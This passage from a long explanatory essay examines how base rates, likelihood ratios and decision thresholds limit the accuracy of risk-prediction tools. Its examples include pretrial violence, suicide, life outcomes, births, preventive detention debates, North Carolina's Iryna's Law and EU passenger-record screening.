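More recent reviews give similar AUCs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 across six pretrial tools and 0.42 to 0.82 across nine sentencing tools, with the sentencing range narrowing to 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. They add that very few studies check calibration, so courts often don't know whether the stated probabilities are accurate.

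Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* that pretrial tools have "acceptable accuracy". By the bell-curve conversion, for an outcome with a base rate of 3%, flags from tools at the two ends of the pretrial range would be right 7% and 12% of the time (their PPVs). These figures are consistent with "acceptable accuracy" because that phrase describes how well the tools rank defendants.

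### Suicide and self-harm

For about 50 years, hospitals have used questionnaires to identify suicidal patients, with poor results. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and found that machine learning on electronic health records did no better than the questionnaires, though many researchers had hoped it would.

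The most relevant studies follow a whole group of patients to see who later dies. In these studies, suicide algorithms had a sensitivity of 45%, a false positive rate of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 9.9 (margin of error 3.8 to 21.9). This is a stronger signal than any of the violence tools gave. But only 0.7% of the patients died by suicide within a year, so the PPV was 6%.

The pooled AUC was 0.69, which would imply a sensitivity of 17% rather than 45% if scores followed bell curves. Part of the mismatch may arise because Spittal and colleagues pooled AUC and sensitivity separately, from studies that differ greatly. Another possible reason is that a small group of patients, such as those with several recent attempts, scores far above everyone else. In that case, the conversion table could underestimate the tool's sensitivity at a high threshold.

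Some results look much better because of how researchers chose their subjects. In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have already harmed themselves and pick others for comparison. For self-harm, the pooled AUC was 0.93 in these studies and 0.80 in studies of whole groups. The PPV can be even more misleading. In a Turkish study by Cansel (2023) that compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy volunteers, 84% of the flags were correct, but 45% of the 218 subjects had attempted suicide. With the same likelihood ratio of 6.2 and the 2.1% base rate that Spittal and colleagues use for self-harm, the PPV would be 12%. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

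Very large studies show how often such flags would be wrong in practice. Simon (2018) used 3.6 million records of patients at US mental health clinics to predict suicide within 90 days. The likelihood ratio was 11, and the PPV was 0.3%, or about one suicide for every 330 flags. Coley (2023) studied similar patients and reported a likelihood ratio of over 850, an extreme outlier in the review's table. That figure is hard to take at face value because two other studies of such patients found ratios of 11 and 13. Even with that ratio, 86% of Coley's flags were wrong.

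Most flags are correct only when the outcome is common. Spittal and colleagues calculate that a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.1% for suicide in the general population and 17% for suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm. The PPV is 66% for repeated self-harm, which affects 16% of patients within a year of such treatment.

They conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. Supporters can reply that risk is still very concentrated. In Simon's study, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides. This is a reasonable argument for offering those patients something cheap and harmless, such as a phone call, but a much weaker one for admitting them to hospital. The other 52% of suicides were among patients who were not flagged.

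### Grades, evictions and other life outcomes

Violence and suicide may be special cases, but social scientists have also tested how well they can predict more ordinary events, using far more information about each person than a court or benefit office usually has.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams competed to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including the child's school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. They had thousands of facts about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The usual measure of accuracy was R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) report in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that the best model for grades had an R² of 0.19. The winning models did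 only slightly better than a simple formula with four indicators.

To test whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues predicted 484 outcomes for the same families in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026), training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for every family. The median gain in R² over a model with a single indicator was 0.01.

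A few things were much more predictable, such as the child's height, whether the parents were married, and household income. Most of these change slowly or follow a regular course. A formula using only the child's sex and height at age nine predicted height as well as the winning model did.

For rare events, a tool can rank people acceptably well and still leave more than 95% of the variation in their outcomes unexplained. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.70 for an event with a base rate of 6% corresponds to an R² of only 0.03 to 0.04. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that R² is hard to compare between yes-or-no outcomes with different base rates. In the Challenge, base rates ranged from 6% for eviction to 23% for job training.

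### Whether more data and newer models have helped

The Challenge had data on only a few thousand families, and most of its models were of types that are now old. A recent competition in the Netherlands offered far more data. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. Some could use government registers with up to 25 years of records on the income, jobs, housing and family of everyone in the country aged 18 to 45, nearly six million people. Births are also easier to study than crimes, because the registers record almost every birth.

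The best register model correctly flagged 64% of the people who had a child and wrongly flagged 9% of those who did not. The base rate was 15%, and 55% of the people the model flagged had a child. The model did much better than a basic demographic formula, but more data of the same kind would hardly have improved it, since the gains became marginal after about 100,000 people.

A survey of 1,382 people gave better predictions than the registers. The best survey model had a PPV of 91%, but this figure is rough because the test group had only 395 people. Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child. A model using only the answers to that question outperformed most of the submissions. Agencies that predict harm can't rely on asking people what they intend to do, because someone who plans to commit fraud has a strong reason to lie.

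Two of the register teams used newer methods. One trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, on sequences of life events, and the other fine-tuned a large language model on life histories written as text. Both scored 0.57 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV. The winner, a more conventional model built from decision trees, scored 0.59.

In these studies of health records, too, newer methods did little better than simpler ones. In the study of adolescents, a modern tree-based method had an AUC of 0.867 and ordinary logistic regression had 0.864. One of the newest models in the suicide review, a transformer that Yang (2025) tested on 126,800 veterans leaving psychiatric wards, had a likelihood ratio of 12. Seven years earlier, Simon's much simpler model had a ratio of 11, though with different patients. In criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi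 find mixed evidence that machine learning beats older formulas. They suggest that it has little information to learn from, usually a few facts such as age, past crimes and employment. Machine learning gains most from rich material such as text, sound and video.

Language models have made gains with such material. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, models used essays by Britons born in 1958 to predict cognitive ability and educational results about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes each event in whole life histories in words and trains a language model to make predictions from these descriptions. Researchers can then use the model to generate, for example, all the events until someone's retirement. But predicting a person's education or the general course of their life is a different task from finding the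 one person in 100 who will commit a violent crime.

Cantrell and colleagues leave open how well the newest models would predict their 484 outcomes. They also note that prediction is harder for real agencies in one respect, because a model must make predictions about people who come after those in its training data, and old patterns may no longer hold.

The table compares the likelihood ratios from these fields. The last column assumes that each ratio would stay the same if the outcome affected 1% of people.

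| Outcome | Source | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | PPV | PPV at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (moderate or high risk) | Fazel and colleagues | 32% | 1.4 | 41% | 1% |
| Violent reoffending (COMPAS) | Pollanen | 17% | 4.3 | 47% | 4% |
| Birth, from registers | Sivak and colleagues | 15% | 7 | 55% | 7% |
| Self-harm | Spittal and colleagues | 2.1% | 9.4 | 17% | 9% |
| Suicide | Spittal and colleagues | 0.7% | 9.9 | 6% | 9% |
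| Birth, from a survey | Sivak and colleagues | 22% | 33 | 91% | 25% |

The PPVs in the fifth column vary mostly with the base rate. The suicide algorithms have a higher likelihood ratio than the violence tools but a far lower PPV.

### Why the predictions fall short

To find out why the Challenge's models had failed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They chose many whose child had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted. The lead interviewer knew neither the prediction nor the grades. Their analysis divides a model's average squared error into two parts:

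prediction error = variation among people with identical records + error in estimating the average for those people

Better methods and more cases can reduce the second part but not the first, because the model cannot tell these people apart. The interviews suggested three reasons why children with similar records have different outcomes.

Some events that affect an outcome happen after data collection ends. Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Smaller events also mattered. Charles took his online classes for one term in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15.

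The survey omitted other available facts. While Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grade average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.

Some of the recorded facts were also too crude. Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest of four answers, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted an average of 2.71 for her, and her actual average was 1.25.

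People can find a story to explain almost any outcome once they know it, and 40 interviews can't show how much each cause contributes. But the three causes have different implications for future systems. If missing facts are the main problem, agencies could predict better by collecting more about everyone, but people would have less privacy. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of extra questions that would have helped much, because the missing facts differed from one family to the next. Each extra fact also makes learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 facts in the survey were a yes or no, there would be far more possible combinations than people who have ever lived.

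Fixing crude measurement requires better records, not just more of them. In tools that predict crime, the problem affects both the inputs and the outcomes being predicted, because arrests are a poor record of what people have done and of what they go on to do.

If predictions fail because of later events, more detailed records can't fix them, and an agency can only predict less far ahead. Cantrell and colleagues point out that many tools in use predict outcomes weeks or months ahead, while their own study covered six years, so those tools may well be more accurate. But fewer people have the outcome in a shorter period. In the figures Spittal and colleagues use, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, and 2.1% do so within four weeks. At the four-week rate, even a likelihood ratio of 20 would give a PPV of only 30%.

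Sivak and colleagues estimated the role of chance in predicting births. They simulated a population in which a model was given everyone's age, partnership and intentions, so that only luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception remained unknown. The best possible F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.96, depending on how many births result from failed contraception, while the best register model scored 0.59. This luck explains only part of the shortfall. The rest could come from missing facts and imperfect methods, or from other luck that the simulation left out, such as losing a job or a partner.

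Nobody has produced a comparable ceiling for predicting violence, so better prediction may be possible. But an assault often depends on whom a person meets and what they say to each other, and it is difficult to see how an agency could record that in advance.

### Whether people predict any better

Judges, doctors and social workers made predictions long before they had risk scores, and defenders of the scores argue that unaided judgement is usually no better. Meehl made this argument in a 1954 book, the year before his paper with Rosen on base rates. Fazel and colleagues report that structured tools predict antisocial behaviour more accurately than unstructured clinical opinion, citing Ægisdóttir and colleagues' 2006 meta-analysis of 56 years of research. Lundberg and colleagues describe a study in which Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that replacing judges' bail decisions with a machine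 learning model could cut the number of people in pretrial detention by 40% without increasing crime.

The advantage may come from the structure as much as from the statistics. Some tools in Fazel and colleagues' review calculate a probability, while others have a professional consider a fixed list of factors and then make the final judgement. The two kinds performed about equally well.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between algorithms and people give mixed results and are hard to carry out fairly. A judge may notice something that the file omits, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but may also be tired or put too much weight on a defendant's manner. Experiments usually give people and algorithms the same short list of facts, so people can't use what they might have noticed in person. Studies of real decisions avoid this problem, but they have to estimate what detained defendants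 would have done if released. The 40% figure depends on such estimates.

Even if the defenders are right, the comparison only shows that a court shouldn't expect better predictions from a judge working alone. A judge whose intuition has a likelihood ratio of 4 will be wrong about rare violence as often as a tool with the same ratio. The argument also assumes that somebody would have judged the person anyway. That is true of defendants, since a judge has to decide whether to release each of them, but not of most people whose benefit claims or messages a computer scans. Without the scan, no official would have formed any opinion of them.

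## Choosing the threshold and weighing the two errors

An agency that can't get a better tool can still choose the score at which it flags someone. Moving this threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, so the agency has to decide how many needless flags it will accept for each case it catches.

### What a stricter threshold does

Suppose a court uses a tool with an AUC of 0.70 to score 100,000 defendants, 3% of whom would commit a violent offence if released. If the scores follow bell curves, the court gets these results as it raises the threshold.

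| False positive rate | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Right flags | Wrong flags | Violent defendants missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 1.5 | 2,312 | 48,500 | 688 | 5% |
| 20% | 46% | 2.3 | 1,381 | 19,400 | 1,619 | 7% |
| 5% | 18% | 3.7 | 550 | 4,850 | 2,450 | 10% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7 | 170 | 970 | 2,830 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.4 | 28 | 97 | 2,972 | 23% |

From the top row to the bottom, the PPV rises fivefold, but the court goes from missing under a quarter of the violent defendants to missing 99% of them. Even in the bottom row, more than three-quarters of the flags are wrong. For half the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio would have to be 32. Even a ratio of 30 needs a threshold that only about one harmless person in a million reaches. At that threshold, a country that scored a million defendants a year would flag about two. One of the two would be violent,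 and the country would miss the other 30,000 or so violent defendants.

The bell-curve assumption is least reliable at such extremes, and real scores can do better than it predicts. In *How wide to make the net in actuarial tools?*, Wheeler describes testing a violence tool for a police department. In a sample of over 200,000 people, the top 1,000 scores included 30 of the 100 violent cases, a likelihood ratio of about 60. The ratio may be so high because most people in a sample that large have little in their records and are easy to rule out. But only about one person in 2,000 was violent, so 97% of those 1,000 flags were wrong.

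### The cost rule

Decision theory gives a rule for choosing the threshold, provided that someone can say how bad each error is. Let p be the chance that a person has the outcome, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the agency acts, it makes a mistake only when the person would have been harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN. The principle, as set out by Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, is to choose the option with the lower expected cost. The agency should therefore act when

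p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and solving for p gives

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The right threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the agency should act on any risk above 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. If the two are equally bad, it should act only on risks above 50%.

Judging a tool by its accuracy assumes that the two errors are equally bad, which is why Meehl and Rosen's test requires a PPV above 50%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, give the example of a $250 theft that carries a maximum sentence of a year in jail. Choosing the most accurate classifier for such cases means treating a year of wrongful imprisonment as no worse than letting a shoplifter go. Yet they surveyed papers from three major machine learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was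 the most common measure at two of them, including one devoted to fairness and accountability.

Under the rule, flagging can be worthwhile even when most flags are wrong. With the court's tool and a threshold of 4.8%, the court would flag 39% of the violent defendants and 15% of the others, and about 93% of its flags would be wrong. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the errors would do as much harm as about 51,500 false alarms, compared with 60,000 if the court flagged nobody. A court that accepts the 20-to-1 ratio should therefore use the flag. If it thought the two errors equally bad, the threshold would be 50% and it should flag almost nobody, because only about one harmless defendant in five million would score above that.

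The rule works only if the tool's probabilities are accurate. If a tool's estimates are double everyone's true risk, a court that means to act at a 4.8% risk will act at 2.4%. Recalibration can correct this error.

Deciding how much weight to give each error is harder than calculating the threshold. In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, Monahan and Silver (2003) asked 26 judges how likely violence would have to be before they would briefly commit someone to a psychiatric hospital. As a group, the judges chose 26%, which implies that they thought a missed act of violence was about three times as bad as a needless commitment. But their individual answers varied greatly, so whether a patient is committed might depend on which judge hears the case.

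Some of this disagreement is legitimate. Flores and colleagues point out that men with prostate cancer differ in how they weigh a longer life against impotence and incontinence, and they recommend testing tools across a range of relative weights for the two errors. A patient can apply his own weights when he decides about treatment, but a defendant is subject to the judge's.

### Thresholds set by capacity

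Many agencies set the threshold without weighing the two errors. A benefit office with 500 inspectors, who can each take one case, might flag the 500 highest scores. This keeps the inspectors' workload constant, but the share of flags that are wrong still depends on the base rate of fraud. If the office scores 100,000 claims with a tool whose AUC is 0.70, the top 500 will include about 88 fraudulent claims when the base rate is 3%, 32 when it is 1%, and 3 when it is 0.1%.

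Flagging the highest scores is a sensible way to ration a fixed number of inspections, but it doesn't show whether 500 is the right number. Under the cost rule, the office should keep inspecting until the next claim's chance of fraud falls below the threshold. At a base rate of 3%, another 500 inspections would find about 65 more fraudulent claims. Whether they are worth doing depends on how much an inspection costs the office and burdens the claimant. In Wheeler's example, the police department takes about 1,000 names, and its staff use other intelligence to choose a few for a list of chronic offenders. He found that the tool could still distinguish violent people from others down to about the 6,000th name.

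Flores and colleagues distinguish these rationed decisions from independent ones, where the choice about one person doesn't affect the choice about the next. They treat bail as independent, since a judge who detains one defendant doesn't have to release another. A judge therefore has to decide how much risk justifies detention and can't rely on the jail's capacity to set the threshold.

### The number needed to detain

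The *number needed to detain* is the number of flagged defendants a court must lock up to prevent one violent offence. It equals 1 ÷ PPV. Pollanen adapts it from medicine's number needed to treat, which is how many patients must have a treatment for one to benefit. He gives these figures for a tool with a likelihood ratio of 4.

| Base rate of violent re-arrest | Number needed to detain |
|---|---|
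| 5% | 6 |
| 3% | 9 |
| 2% | 13 |
| 1% | 25 |

According to Pollanen, effective medical treatments have a number needed to treat between 3 and 100, so 9 would be good for a drug. But a patient can refuse a drug, and most drugs do far less harm than months in jail.

The number leaves out how long people stay in jail. Pollanen's base rates cover pretrial periods of six months to two years. If nine people each spend six months in jail, preventing one offence takes 54 months of detention. The number also leaves out violence between prisoners.

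### How much risk justifies detention

Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, try to work out how many detentions preventing one crime can justify. They start from US constitutional law, which allows detention before trial when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the defendant's interest in liberty. On their reading, detention must therefore prevent more harm than it causes, and a court must count the harm to the detainee in full because the law forbids punishment before conviction.

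The rule above counts detention as harmful only when it is a mistake, but jail also harms people who would have offended. If p is the probability that someone would offend if released, C is the harm of detaining them and L is the harm of the offence, detention does more good than harm when p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L.

Stevenson and Mayson compared the two harms by asking people to imagine themselves as both the detainee and the victim. They asked, for example, whether respondents would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary. The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. People with experience of jail or crime gave similar answers.

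By this measure, jailing people for a month is worthwhile only if each detention prevents, on average, at least one serious assault. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Stevenson and Mayson's version for general readers in The Appeal, describes a case that might qualify, in which a person has a 50% chance of committing a serious assault within two weeks and the court jails them for only those two weeks. No existing tool can identify such people. In studies of COMPAS, people in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one offence, and would do about 40 times as much harm as it prevented.

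That factor of 40 leaves a wide margin for error. Many assaults never lead to an arrest, but even if only one in four did, the factor would still be 10. Stevenson and Mayson leave out public spending on crime and the fear it causes, on the grounds that jail imposes similar burdens. Their conclusion is less secure for killings and rapes, because the comparison uses a nonsexual assault. If the offence prevented were more than 40 times as bad as that assault, the 40 detentions would be worth it.

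US jails hold almost 500,000 people awaiting trial on any given day, far more than this reasoning could justify. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts and the public give less weight to a detainee's welfare than to a victim's, perhaps because they assume the detainee is guilty. Both writers find this very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, though they admit the intuition is strong.

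In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson asks the same question about lighter restraints, such as GPS monitoring. The rule for weighing the two errors allows milder responses at a lower level of risk because they do less harm to people wrongly flagged.

### The case for acting on low probabilities

Some legal scholars reject the whole calculation and hold that the state should never jail a responsible adult solely to prevent a future crime. Allen and Laudan (2011), in *Deadly Dilemmas III*, reply that governments already confine people to prevent harm, for example through quarantine and psychiatric commitment. They argue that if the state gave up preventive detention, people it could have protected would become victims of crime.

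In *Deadly Dilemmas II*, Laudan and Allen (2009) propose denying bail to people who are accused of a violent crime and have several earlier convictions, unless the defendant can show that he is not a danger. They estimate that this would jail another 116,000 people a year for about 45 days each, of whom at most 46,000 would be innocent. It would also prevent an estimated 87,000 violent crimes, or 1.9 for each innocent person jailed. They expect that even innocent people would rather spend 45 days in jail than suffer 1.9 violent crimes.

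Stevenson and Mayson's respondents might well agree, since by their answers 45 days in jail is about as bad as one and a half serious assaults. The bigger disagreement is over how many crimes detention prevents. A month of detention prevents half a violent crime by Laudan and Allen's figures and 0.025 by the COMPAS figure, a twentyfold difference.

Laudan and Allen also count only innocent detainees, because a convicted defendant's time in jail usually comes off his sentence. Even by that count, if 40% of the 40 COMPAS detainees were innocent, preventing one offence would still mean jailing innocent people for a total of 16 months.

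Laudan and Allen's crime figure depends heavily on assumptions. They attribute about 80,000 violent crimes a year to 20,000 long-term fugitives by assuming that each commits two a year for two years. They also add 45,000 new felonies by people on bail and count them all as violent, although the re-arrest rate behind that number covers felonies of every kind. Arrest records undercount crime, but this would explain the whole gap between their figure and Stevenson and Mayson's only if police made an arrest for just one violent offence in 20. Stevenson and Mayson's figure is probably much closer to the truth.

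The case for detention is stronger when the harm is death. Laudan and Allen calculate that a person on felony bail is about 100 times as likely to kill as an ordinary citizen. The absolute risk is still small. Of 1.1 million people released on bail in 2005, about 1,400, or one in 800, were arrested for homicide. But if a death is 1,000 times as bad as a needless detention, a court should detain anyone whose risk is above 0.1%. The average person on felony bail exceeds that, so the court should then detain all of them and would not need a risk tool.

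Laudan and Allen come close to accepting this. They say that denying bail to everyone accused of a violent crime would probably be better than the current system, though they prefer their narrower rule. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to give less weight to a death, give more weight to detention, or hold that defendants have rights that such a calculation can't override.

### Why a public failure lowers the threshold

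Officials have reasons of their own to prefer detaining a harmless person to releasing a dangerous one. Reporters will identify a judge who frees a man who then kills someone, but no one can prove she was wrong to jail a man who would have harmed nobody. Ouss and Stevenson (2022), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, cite a man in Wisconsin who was free on $1,000 bail when he drove into a parade and killed six people. The court took the official who had set his bail off criminal cases. OpenAI came under similar pressure after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

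In 2018, Philadelphia prosecutors stopped asking for cash bail for many lesser offences. The share of defendants whom magistrates released without bail or supervision rose by 11 percentage points, and Ouss and Stevenson found no increase in missed hearings or new crimes. Magistrates had apparently been imposing many conditions that did no good, and the researchers suggest fear of blame as one possible reason. The number of people in detention didn't change, so we can't tell from this study whether courts could safely release more of the people they detain.

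North Carolina tightened its pretrial release rules after a single killing. In August 2025, a man stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a 23-year-old Ukrainian refugee, to death on a train in Charlotte. The next month the legislature passed Iryna's Law, which restricts the release of people accused of violence and ends release on a written promise to appear in court. UNC School of Government's *Iryna's Law and Pretrial Release* (2026) notes that the law also changed how the state may discipline magistrates.

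A stricter decision probably would not have saved her. According to the Border Belt Independent, a local news site, a magistrate had released the suspect that January after his arrest for allegedly misusing 911. The maximum sentence for that charge was 45 days, so he would have been free again long before August.

Jail numbers in several counties have risen since the law took effect in December 2025. The main jail in Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, held 1,619 people that month and more than 2,000 within six months. The cause is disputed. Crumpler, a reporter for North Carolina Health News, reported that the December figure was already 18% higher than a year earlier, and that the sheriff attributed that increase partly to a separate law on holding immigrants. An official at the state sheriffs' association blames a backlog of transfers to state prisons. He also says that many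 judges and magistrates stopped setting low bonds for violent offenders in reaction to the killing, not the law. If so, they lowered their threshold for detention without new evidence about the defendants.

The burden of extra detention is visible mainly in totals. Axios' *Iryna's Law will lead to dangerous Mecklenburg jail overcrowding, sheriff warns* (2025) reports that the law came with no new money for jails. In May 2026, Robeson County had 501 people in a jail built for 410, and its sheriff was buying cots.

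## Screening whole populations, repeatedly and with many rules

An agency can produce many more wrong flags without changing its threshold by extending a check to people nobody suspects, repeating the check on the same people, or adding rules that trigger a flag.

### From suspects to everyone

Doctors usually test people who already have symptoms of a disease, such as a distinctive rash and a high fever. According to Scientific American, the disease is far more common among these people than in the general population. An agency that extends a check from suspects to everyone loses the advantage of this higher base rate, as in the polygraph example.

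Suppose the police have a check that flags 90% of smugglers and only 1% of other people. They first use it on 1,000 suspects, 100 of whom are smugglers. They then extend it to the rest of a city of one million, which includes another 100 smugglers whom no one suspects.

| People checked | Smugglers | Right flags | Wrong flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 suspects | 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| The other 999,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,989 | 0.9% |
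| Everyone | 200 | 180 | 9,998 | 1.8% |

The likelihood ratio is 90 in every row. Widening the check doubles the number of smugglers found but adds 111 wrong flags for each extra smuggler. The police should base the decision to widen it on the middle row, because they would have had the first 90 right flags anyway. If they look only at the bottom row, the extension seems twice as precise as it is.

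Terrorism is much rarer than smuggling. The security expert Bruce Schneier once estimated that a search of phone records and other personal data would produce roughly tens of millions of false alarms for each real threat it uncovered. Such a search can occasionally find a terrorist, so Scientific American's conclusion that data mining for terrorists will fail is too strong as a general rule. But investigators would have to work through an enormous number of harmless people first.

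The US Border Patrol has recently begun targeting people who aren't suspects. In *predictive policing*, a page of posts on Techdirt, Cushing and Masnick relay a 404 Media report on its Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. These teams analyse Americans' financial activity and pass what they find to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. In Montana, police stopped one such man over an obstructed licence plate and charged him with drunk driving. Without a count of the stops that found nothing, this one charge can't show how often the teams are right.

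### Checking the same people again

A false positive rate describes a single check. If the rate is q, a harmless person has a chance of 1 − q of getting through one check without a flag, and a chance of (1 − q)ⁿ of getting through n independent checks. So

share of harmless people flagged at least once = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each check has a false positive rate of 1% and errors are independent, 39% of harmless travelers would be flagged at least once over 50 checks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Someone who flies about once a week would go through that many checks in a year. To keep the share at 1% over 50 checks, the agency would need a false positive rate of 0.02% on each one.

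The accumulation of false flags matters most when an agency keeps old flags on file. Suppose each check flags 70% of people with the outcome and 1% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 70. At a base rate of 1%, a flag from one check has a PPV of 41%. After 50 independent checks, nearly everyone with the outcome has a flag on file, but so do 39% of the others. Having any flag on file then has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5 and a PPV of 2.5%.

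Real checks are rarely independent. A traveller who is wrongly flagged today because he has the same name as a wanted man will probably be flagged again on his next flight. The table shows the effect of such correlation on 100,000 harmless people who each go through 50 checks. The average false positive rate is 1% in every row, so each row has about 50,000 wrong flags.

| Pattern of errors | People flagged at least once | Share of wrong flags on the 1,000 most-flagged people |
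|---|---|---|
| Independent | 39,500 | 6% |
| 1,000 people have a 50% chance each time, the others about 0.5% | 23,100 | 50% |
| The same people every time | 1,000 | 100% |

Correlation spares most people but concentrates the mistaken flags on a few. In the middle row, 1,000 harmless people get about 25 flags each. An official who opens one of their files may take the flags for overwhelming evidence, although most of them repeat the same mistake. Correlation also makes repeated checks less useful, because a smuggler whose record looks ordinary will probably pass the next check for the same reason he passed the last.

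### Combining rules

Many systems flag anyone who meets at least one of several rules. The system's false positive rate can then be as high as the sum of its rules' false positive rates, and it is close to that sum if the rules rarely flag the same harmless people. Twenty independent rules that each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless people will together flag about 9.5% of them.

The agency can instead require several rules to agree. Suppose it screens 100,000 people, 1% of whom have the outcome, using three independent rules. Each rule flags 40% of people with the outcome and 5% of the others.

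| Condition for a flag | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule used alone | 40% | 5% | 400 | 4,950 | 7% |
| Any of the three | 78% | 14% | 784 | 14,120 | 5% |
| At least two | 35% | 0.7% | 352 | 718 | 33% |
| All three | 6% | 0.01% | 64 | 12 | 84% |

If all three rules must agree, most flags are right, but the agency misses 936 of the 1,000 people it wants to find. Requiring two to agree finds almost as many people as a single rule and produces about a seventh as many wrong flags, but this result depends on the rules being independent. If all three respond to the same fact, they always agree, and every row becomes the same as the first. Most real rules fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement.

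An agency that adds a rule each time it misses a case, without removing any, moves towards the second row. It will catch more people, and each new rule will also add false positives.

### Air passengers in the European Union

The European Union's screening of air passengers combines all three effects. Since 2016, an EU directive has required airlines to hand over *passenger name records* (PNR), which are booking details such as route, payment method and baggage, for everyone who flies into or out of the EU. By 2020, all but one of the participating countries had extended the requirement to flights within the EU, according to the European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020).

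A longer European Commission staff document (2020) describes the screening process. An airline sends passenger records to a national Passenger Information Unit one to two days before departure. A computer compares each record with police databases, such as lists of wanted people and stolen passports, and with a set of targeting rules. One rule might pick out passengers who take a route popular with drug traffickers, buy the ticket at the last moment and pay in cash. A passenger has to meet all three conditions to match that rule, but a match with any one rule or database is enough to be flagged.

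An official then reviews each match and discards or confirms it. The unit sends confirmed matches to the police, customs or another authority, which decides whether to question, search or arrest the passenger. The Commission published these shares for the first two years.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers with an automated match | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers whose match the unit passed on | 0.04% | 0.11% |
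| Share of automated matches discarded | 84% | 81% |
| Discarded matches per million passengers | 2,100 | 4,800 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Although more than four in five automated matches were wrong, the shares are low because nearly everyone screened is harmless, which is also why the police forces' errors per face scanned were low. But the Commission took the low shares as evidence that the systems give "targeted results" and leave most honest travellers alone.

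A passenger's risk of a wrong match also grows with every trip. If discarded matches were independent, someone who took 50 flights at the 2019 rate would have a 21% chance of at least one. But the same people are likely to be wrongly matched repeatedly, since one of the Commission's examples of a false match is a passenger who shares a name with someone in a database. The Commission suggested that airlines might have to collect dates of birth, which would help tell such people apart.

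A confirmed match can still be wrong about the passenger. An official can tell apart two people with the same name, but can't tell from a booking whether a man who paid in cash is carrying drugs. Statewatch's *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel* reports that Germany's federal police received 548 million records in 2024, which led to 1,525 arrests. They also flagged and searched more than 67,000 people without taking further action, or about 44 for each arrest. The police also use the data to follow suspects' movements, so arrests aren't the only useful result. But an airport search is a much greater burden on an innocent traveller than a match that an official discards without the traveller knowing.

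The Commission's figures don't show how well the targeting rules work, because they combine matches from the rules with matches from databases. Finding a wanted person on a passenger list is detection, while flagging passengers who fit the profile of a typical trafficker is closer to prediction and probably much less reliable. The Commission also warned that countries had not fully standardised their statistics. In some countries, the police rarely told the Passenger Information Unit what came of a match, so the unit's staff couldn't learn which of their rules worked.

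### The court's limits and what followed

The Ligue des droits humains, a human rights association, challenged Belgium's version of the law, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), that court's press summary, reports that it upheld the directive, but only on a narrow reading, because the system amounts to "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance.

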